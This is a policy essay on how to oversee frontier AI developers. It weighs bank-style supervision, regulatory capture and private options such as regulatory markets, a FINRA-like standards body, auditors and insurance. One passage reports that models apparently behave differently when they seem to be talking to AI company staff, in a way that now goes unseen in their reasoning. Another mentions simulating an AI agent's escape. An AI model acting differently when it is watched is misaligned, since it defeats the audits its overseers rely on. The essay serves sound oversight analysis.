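AI supervisors might be more tempted than bank examiners to go easy on firms that could later hire them. The United States has thousands of banks, so an examiner who annoys one can apply to many others. An AI specialist who annoyed one of five frontier developers would lose a fifth of the best-paying employers in the field.

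In 2019 the GAO examined how the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, guarded against capture in its large-bank work. The OCC had many of the usual safeguards, but the GAO found weaknesses in how it documented decisions and managed conflicts of interest. Without good records, nobody can later work out why an examiner dropped a criticism. The audit did not measure how often examiners had favoured a bank.

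### Remedies for capture

Wills suggests moving supervisors between companies at least every five years. The best evidence for rotation comes from a bank, where Andrew Hertzberg and two colleagues found in 2010 that loan officers reported more bad news about borrowers, and reported it more accurately, when they expected a colleague to take over soon. Officers who admitted a problem suffered less than those whose successors discovered it.

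Agencies do not always use even this simple remedy. Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, reports that in June 2026 the GAO again criticised the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, for not requiring its case managers to rotate. But rotation also loses the knowledge of the company that a dedicated team is meant to build. An AI agency could limit the loss by moving a few people at a time. A five-year limit would make little difference if the agency's staff were already leaving after two years.

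Cooling-off periods stop officials from joining a firm they have recently overseen. American law makes senior bank examiners wait one year, while Wills suggests several. The patent study supports such a ban, but Lucca, Seru and Trebbi's results suggest that in banking it might prevent little corruption. It would also put off recruits, since a two-year wait could cost a researcher about $3 million in stock at OpenAI's average stock compensation for 2025. An agency could reduce this loss by paying former staff while they wait, or apply the longest bans only to those who decide whether a release goes ahead.

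Supervisors can also spend less time on the company's premises, as those from the New York Fed came to do, but research on banks suggests that officials learn more when they are close by. A sensible compromise would be to run tests on site and make decisions elsewhere.

Cross-firm reviews put the same question to every company, which makes favouritism easier to see, because a team that has excused a weakness at one developer must explain why another developer doesn't have it. Peter Conti-Brown of the Wharton School has argued for stress tests of AI companies (*Should AI Companies Be Supervised Like Banks?*, Knowledge at Wharton, 2026). A supervisor might, for instance, simulate an AI agent's escape at each developer and compare how long staff took to notice. Bank stress tests helped officials find risks that many firms shared, though there is less evidence that the tests reduced capture.

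The rotation of federal and state examiners at American banks suggests that a second agency with overlapping authority can correct the leniency of the first. This check can fail if one agency can keep the other out, as happened at Washington Mutual. If an AI law created two supervisors, each would need its own legal right to see a developer's records.

### Arbitrary power, widening scope and leaks

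A supervisor with wide discretion could treat companies unfairly or block useful products. But American developers face this risk even without a supervision law. The Center for American Progress calls the administration's "voluntary" review of frontier models a de facto licensing regime. In SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, Ball similarly complains that nobody knows what a developer must do to get a model cleared. A law could at least require supervisors to give written reasons and let companies appeal.

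Bank regulators have gone further and narrowed what examiners may criticise. The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, said in Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands* that a new rule would focus oversight without weakening it. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap such limits because they could stop examiners from keeping up with new threats from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Such limits would be especially risky for an AI supervisor, since nobody can list in advance all the faults it should look for. Letting firms appeal and requiring officials to give written reasons restrains those officials without limiting which faults they may criticise.

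Wills also expects pressure to widen a supervisor's scope. An agency set up to prevent catastrophes might take on privacy, discrimination and other problems until it had little time for its original job. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, for example, raised far more problems with its computer systems, data and suppliers than with its interest-rate risk. Wills would limit the mandate to the most serious risks. Bennett adds that other problems need their own regulators, because otherwise people will keep bringing those problems to the one agency with access to developers.

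Giving an agency access also creates a security risk. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a blog post against bank-style supervision, argues that the American government cannot protect AI secrets from Chinese spies or its own leakers. The worry is reasonable, given that in 2025 the OCC disclosed that hackers had got into its officials' emails, some of which discussed the financial condition of banks. JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly cut back what they sent the agency electronically.

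Bennett proposes that supervisors inspect models at the developer's offices and never take a copy away. That would protect the models but not the supervisors' notes, and a list of a developer's security weaknesses would be very useful to a thief. Officials could keep the most sensitive notes on site too, but they would then depend on the company to keep those notes safe.

### Political direction

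Every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, according to Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. A president could therefore tell an AI supervisor to overlook a friendly company or delay a critic's new model. Supervision is more open to this abuse than fixed rules are, because officials have more discretion and the public sees less of what they do.

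*Experts Everywhere* quotes two Wharton professors who accept that the president should be able to remove the agency's leaders. They would protect only the expert staff from daily political pressure. This would help the staff give honest advice, but the leaders could still ignore it. Bank supervision since 2025 shows how much new leaders can change without a new law.

Housing the supervisor at the Federal Reserve would not reliably solve the problem. Campbell (2026) reports in *What comes next for the Fed's regulatory independence?* that differences between two recent Supreme Court rulings leave the Fed's independence as a bank regulator open to challenge. Lawfare argues that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one federal agency to another, and that the choice should depend on expertise. It notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, one candidate, lacks the technical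 skill and security clearances to evaluate dangerous models.

Supervisors whom the president cannot dismiss offer more protection. New York's office will answer to the state and the AI Office answers to the European Commission, so either could pursue a danger that the federal government had chosen to ignore. However, only the AI Office has the right to test a model.

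## Would private auditors or an industry-funded body do better?

A public AI supervisor in the United States would struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and the president could tell it what to do. Gadinis argues that these companies need independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control.

Others have worked out such schemes in more detail. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license private regulators that compete for developers' business. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to check developers' safety claims. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes making developers insure themselves against catastrophes.

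| Proposal | Who pays | Who sets the standard | Who gets access | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Developers pay the regulator they choose | Government sets the goals, private regulators the methods | The private regulator | The private regulator can fine developers, and government can revoke its licence |
| Standards body | Mostly industry | The body | The body, up to 30 days before a release | At first nobody, but later a model that failed could not go on sale in the US |
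| Auditing | Usually the developer | An overseer of auditors, with government approval | Auditors, including to confidential records | The overseer can strike off auditors, while buyers and insurers put pressure on developers |
| Insurance | Developers, through premiums | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer, by raising premiums or refusing cover |

### Competing regulators and the credit-rating agencies

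Suppose a government wants to stop frontier models from helping terrorists make biological weapons. Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, it would require every frontier developer to have a contract with a licensed testing company by a set date. A panel of experts would license only companies whose tests justified high confidence in a model's safety, and would keep re-examining them. Developers could switch between licensed companies, so the companies would compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they could not compete by being lenient, because a company that missed the government's goals would lose its licence.

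Hadfield and Clark think that regulating AI will require new technology, such as software that monitors models automatically, and that governments are bad at taking the risks needed to invent it. A market for private regulation could attract investors and engineers from AI companies. Several countries could also license the same private regulator, so developers would not have to deal with each government separately. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the outcome.

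Credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, show what can go wrong when firms choose who judges them. The agencies used to charge investors but began charging borrowers in the 1970s, Moody's a few years before Standard & Poor's. John Jiang and two colleagues found in 2012 that during those few years Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than Standard & Poor's did. Once Standard & Poor's also charged borrowers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

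More competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that the two older agencies' ratings rose and became less accurate at predicting default as a third agency, Fitch, won business. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of them, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

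Hadfield and Clark treat the credit rating agencies as a warning about weak public oversight. The law shielded the agencies from liability for their mistakes, and no official checked their work. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) power over them only in 2006, and even then barred it from regulating their methods.

In a regulatory market, the government would measure results and punish lax private regulators. That could work for self-driving cars, because accidents are common enough to count. Catastrophes are too rare for that, so officials would have to judge the tests instead. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need their own technical experts.

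Hadfield and Clark also argue that a government can watch five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 companies. This advantage disappears at the frontier, where there are only about five developers. If three regulators shared five clients, at least one would have a single client and depend on it to stay in business. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition may fail where so few companies develop a particular kind of AI.

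### A FINRA for AI

Hassabis modelled his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds to set and enforce rules for its own members, usually under a public agency's supervision. Nearly every brokerage that deals with the public must join. FINRA inspects its members and can fine or expel them, while the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals.

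The AI body would test models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. The body would initially consult developers about the tests, but would later write its own and keep them secret. If the danger became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown.

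Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea. David Sacks, a former Trump adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wanted a clear plan for making it compulsory, as well as independent audits. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the administration was considering a similar body.

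In September OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with other leading companies, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the companies had first wanted federal oversight but now reportedly planned a body of their own. After the White House accord two days later, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

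FINRA's record is mixed. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known investment fraud, owned a brokerage that was a member of FINRA, and he had once sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor. FINRA had no authority over the advisory business through which he stole the money, but its own review in 2009 found that its examiners had missed signs worth pursuing.

The SEC did have authority over that business but did worse. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff's business since 1992 but had never checked with an outside party whether his trades were real. In 2006 SEC investigators asked Madoff for his account number at the clearing house that should have held his clients' shares. He expected them to call the clearing house and discover the fraud, but they never called.

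Both bodies also had warnings about Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors about $7 billion. SEC examiners in Texas suspected him in 1997, but their enforcement colleagues did not investigate seriously until 2005. FINRA received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, but its staff doubted that they had authority over the bank deposits he was selling. The SEC supervised FINRA, but this helped little while the SEC was ignoring its own examiners.

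Critics also accuse FINRA of being lenient in its ordinary work. Kahn quotes a former head of enforcement who said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG, a consultancy that works on securities lawsuits, thought at least 13 firms deserved the label.

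An AI equivalent of FINRA would have an even harder job. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so it can expel one with little effect on the public or its own budget. Expelling a member would be much harder for a body with only five.

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes a private body meant to solve these problems. Independent governors would outnumber industry ones, as they do on FINRA's board, 12 to 10. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten its budget. If the body failed to write a rule its public supervisor had requested, the supervisor could write it. Thomas also thinks a private board would resist political pressure better than an agency, because the president could not dismiss its members.

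Congress could in theory give an agency the same money and freedom to hire, but Thomas says it never does. He puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, far more than civil servants can earn. His argument is strong on pay but weaker on funding, because American bank regulators already get their funding from industry fees.

The more power a private body has, the harder it is to keep it independent of government. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, explains that a 1934 law mostly left stock exchanges to govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in if needed. After that system proved inadequate, Congress greatly expanded the SEC's control in 1975. The Constitution also limits the power of private bodies. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed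 the case.

An AI body that could keep a model off the market would need similar supervision. That supervision would bring back the delays that self-regulation is supposed to avoid, and probably some of the president's influence. Frazier would instead set up several specialist bodies to test for different dangers, each under an agency that already knows the field, and leave punishments to public officials. In the Roosevelt Institute article *Financial Crises Teach Us*, Steele (2026) also sees a limited role for self-regulation, but only alongside public oversight.

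### Auditors before and after Enron

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a whole company, including its security, its safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. They describe four levels of audit and want the leading developers to reach the second soon. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and take less on trust.

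The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. An AI audit today might therefore miss a fraud like Volkswagen's.

Company accounts are easier to audit, but auditors still failed badly at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Accounting firms mostly policed one another through peer review. Weeks after Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte published a review that found Andersen's quality control system satisfactory.

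In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. It is a private non-profit, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. Its money comes from compulsory fees, mostly on listed companies. Companies still pay their own auditors, but independent directors must choose them, and the law bans auditors from doing most kinds of consulting for companies they audit.

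Some foreign governments kept the PCAOB's inspectors out. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that foreign auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not. They were more likely, for instance, to report weak financial controls and to warn that a client might fail.

In 2024 PCAOB inspectors still found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 39% of the audits reviewed, many of which the inspectors had chosen because they were risky. The board has also had trouble with the revolving door. An official who left for the accounting firm KPMG in 2015 took confidential inspection plans with him, and others later leaked more, so KPMG knew which audits the inspectors would check.

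Brundage and colleagues propose a similar overseer for AI auditors and say that alternatives to developers paying for their own audits need urgent study. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became far more honest once plants stopped choosing and paying them, which suggests paying AI auditors from a central fund and assigning them to developers at random.

### Can auditors keep up?

AI auditors have no agreed standard like the one accountants use to check a company's accounts, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic would give them about as much access as its own risk teams have and let them publish their findings. It could remove sensitive information but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

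Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless as none. But he feared that auditors who had desks at the company and went to its Friday drinks would find it hard to criticise people they had befriended. The law professor Lilian Edwards called embedding auditors this way "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also objected to the redactions, and METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic lends some support to his objection.

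Models can also complicate audits by behaving differently depending on who they seem to be talking to. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. When the user seemed to be an AI company employee, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. The differences were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person.

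According to Chiodo, auditors also need staff who understand every job in the development team. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a model can make part of an audit misleading within days or weeks.

For now, auditors can reasonably check whether a company ran the tests it promised and how well it protects its models, but they can't certify that a model is safe. The White House accord and Illinois's audit law will increase demand for audits before anyone has agreed what a good audit involves.

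### Insurers and the nuclear industry's own inspectors

Trout's case for insurance rests on the fact that a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that would cost $200 billion. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $500 million, so it would refuse to pay $1 billion a year for safeguards that removed the risk. An insurer covering the full $200 billion would have to charge at least $2 billion a year without the safeguards and much less with them, so an insured developer would save money by installing them.

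Insurance can also make a firm careless, because someone else pays for its accidents. It reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices more than make up for this. Trout admits insurers have sometimes undercharged to win customers, or encouraged firms to comply superficially and hide information. He thinks ordinary insurers would probably handle frontier AI poorly. He wants the law to require insurance only for catastrophes, preferably from one specialist mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The law would also bar a developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owned. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund his research.

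After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants set up a similar body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years and give it a confidential grade. The industry's mutual insurer considers these grades when it sets premiums, and chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting.

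In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO a success. Its members had a strong reason to police one another, because a second serious accident could have closed all their plants. Most also had local monopolies at the time, so they lost little by sharing what they knew about safety. AI developers might likewise all suffer after one company's disaster, but they compete fiercely and guard their methods.

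INPO also relied on the public regulator. It had criticised the management of Peach Bottom for years with little effect before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987. INPO then told the owner's board that senior managers were to blame, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees thought members took INPO's private criticism more seriously because they knew the regulator could step in. Even so, neither body found the hole at Davis-Besse before workers did.

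Nuclear insurance would cover only part of the cost of the largest accidents. American law caps the industry's combined liability for one accident at about $16 billion, while Japan's government estimates that Fukushima will cost well over $100 billion. A mutual insurer for AI developers would face the same problem, and it would have to set premiums without any agreed way to measure the risk.

### Five unresolved questions

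In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations published *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis of the FINRA-style plans by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. They thought such a body could work but identified five problems its designers had not solved.

An industry-funded body would face two problems. The first is staying independent of the companies that pay for it. The arrangement has been compared to credit ratings, and even a board with a majority of public members can drift towards serving interests other than the public's. The second is national security. The body would hold secrets about every leading developer's unreleased models, which would make it a prime target for spies. If intelligence agencies took control to protect those secrets, the body would lose its independence. Without their involvement, it might miss dangers that a foreign rival would find.

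The third problem is legitimacy. Allied governments may not accept an American industry-funded body as a judge of international standards, and the public may not trust it if it ignores jobs and privacy. The fourth is access and talent. Companies currently decide, release by release, what evaluators may see, and they employ most of the people able to do the testing. Finally, there is no settled science for measuring what frontier models can do.

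Nguyen and colleagues would address the conflict of interest by having companies fund shared testing tools but not the work of deciding what counts as safe. This is a better safeguard than adding public members to a board that still depends on industry fees. But the money for standards would have to come from taxpayers or charities, and either could stop paying. A law could guarantee access and higher pay could attract talent, but the measurement problem needs research regardless of who runs the body.

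### Do private bodies replace public ones?

Libertarians reply that public regulators have the same faults and face less pressure to correct them. *Regulating Regulators*, a Cato Journal article, argues that government agencies are "unregulated monopolies" but that market forces hold private regulators to account. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) adds that few clear rules limit the government's power to punish AI companies.

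Good evidence supports the first half of this argument. The SEC missed Madoff's fraud despite repeated warnings, and the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. A public agency will not necessarily do better than a private one.

The evidence that markets punish bad private regulators is weaker. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch still issue about 95% of American credit ratings, despite their failures before 2008. Libertarians can fairly answer that government rules had long required many investors to use ratings from approved agencies, which protected those agencies from competition. But an AI disaster could also hurt people who had never bought anything from the developer and so could not take their business elsewhere.

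Private bodies seem to have worked best when backed by a capable public body, as INPO was by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Foreign auditors also did better work when the PCAOB could inspect them. With private auditors, an AI agency could need fewer staff, because it would recheck a sample of tests instead of running them all. It would still need enough experts to repeat those tests, and the legal right to see the models and records that the auditors saw.
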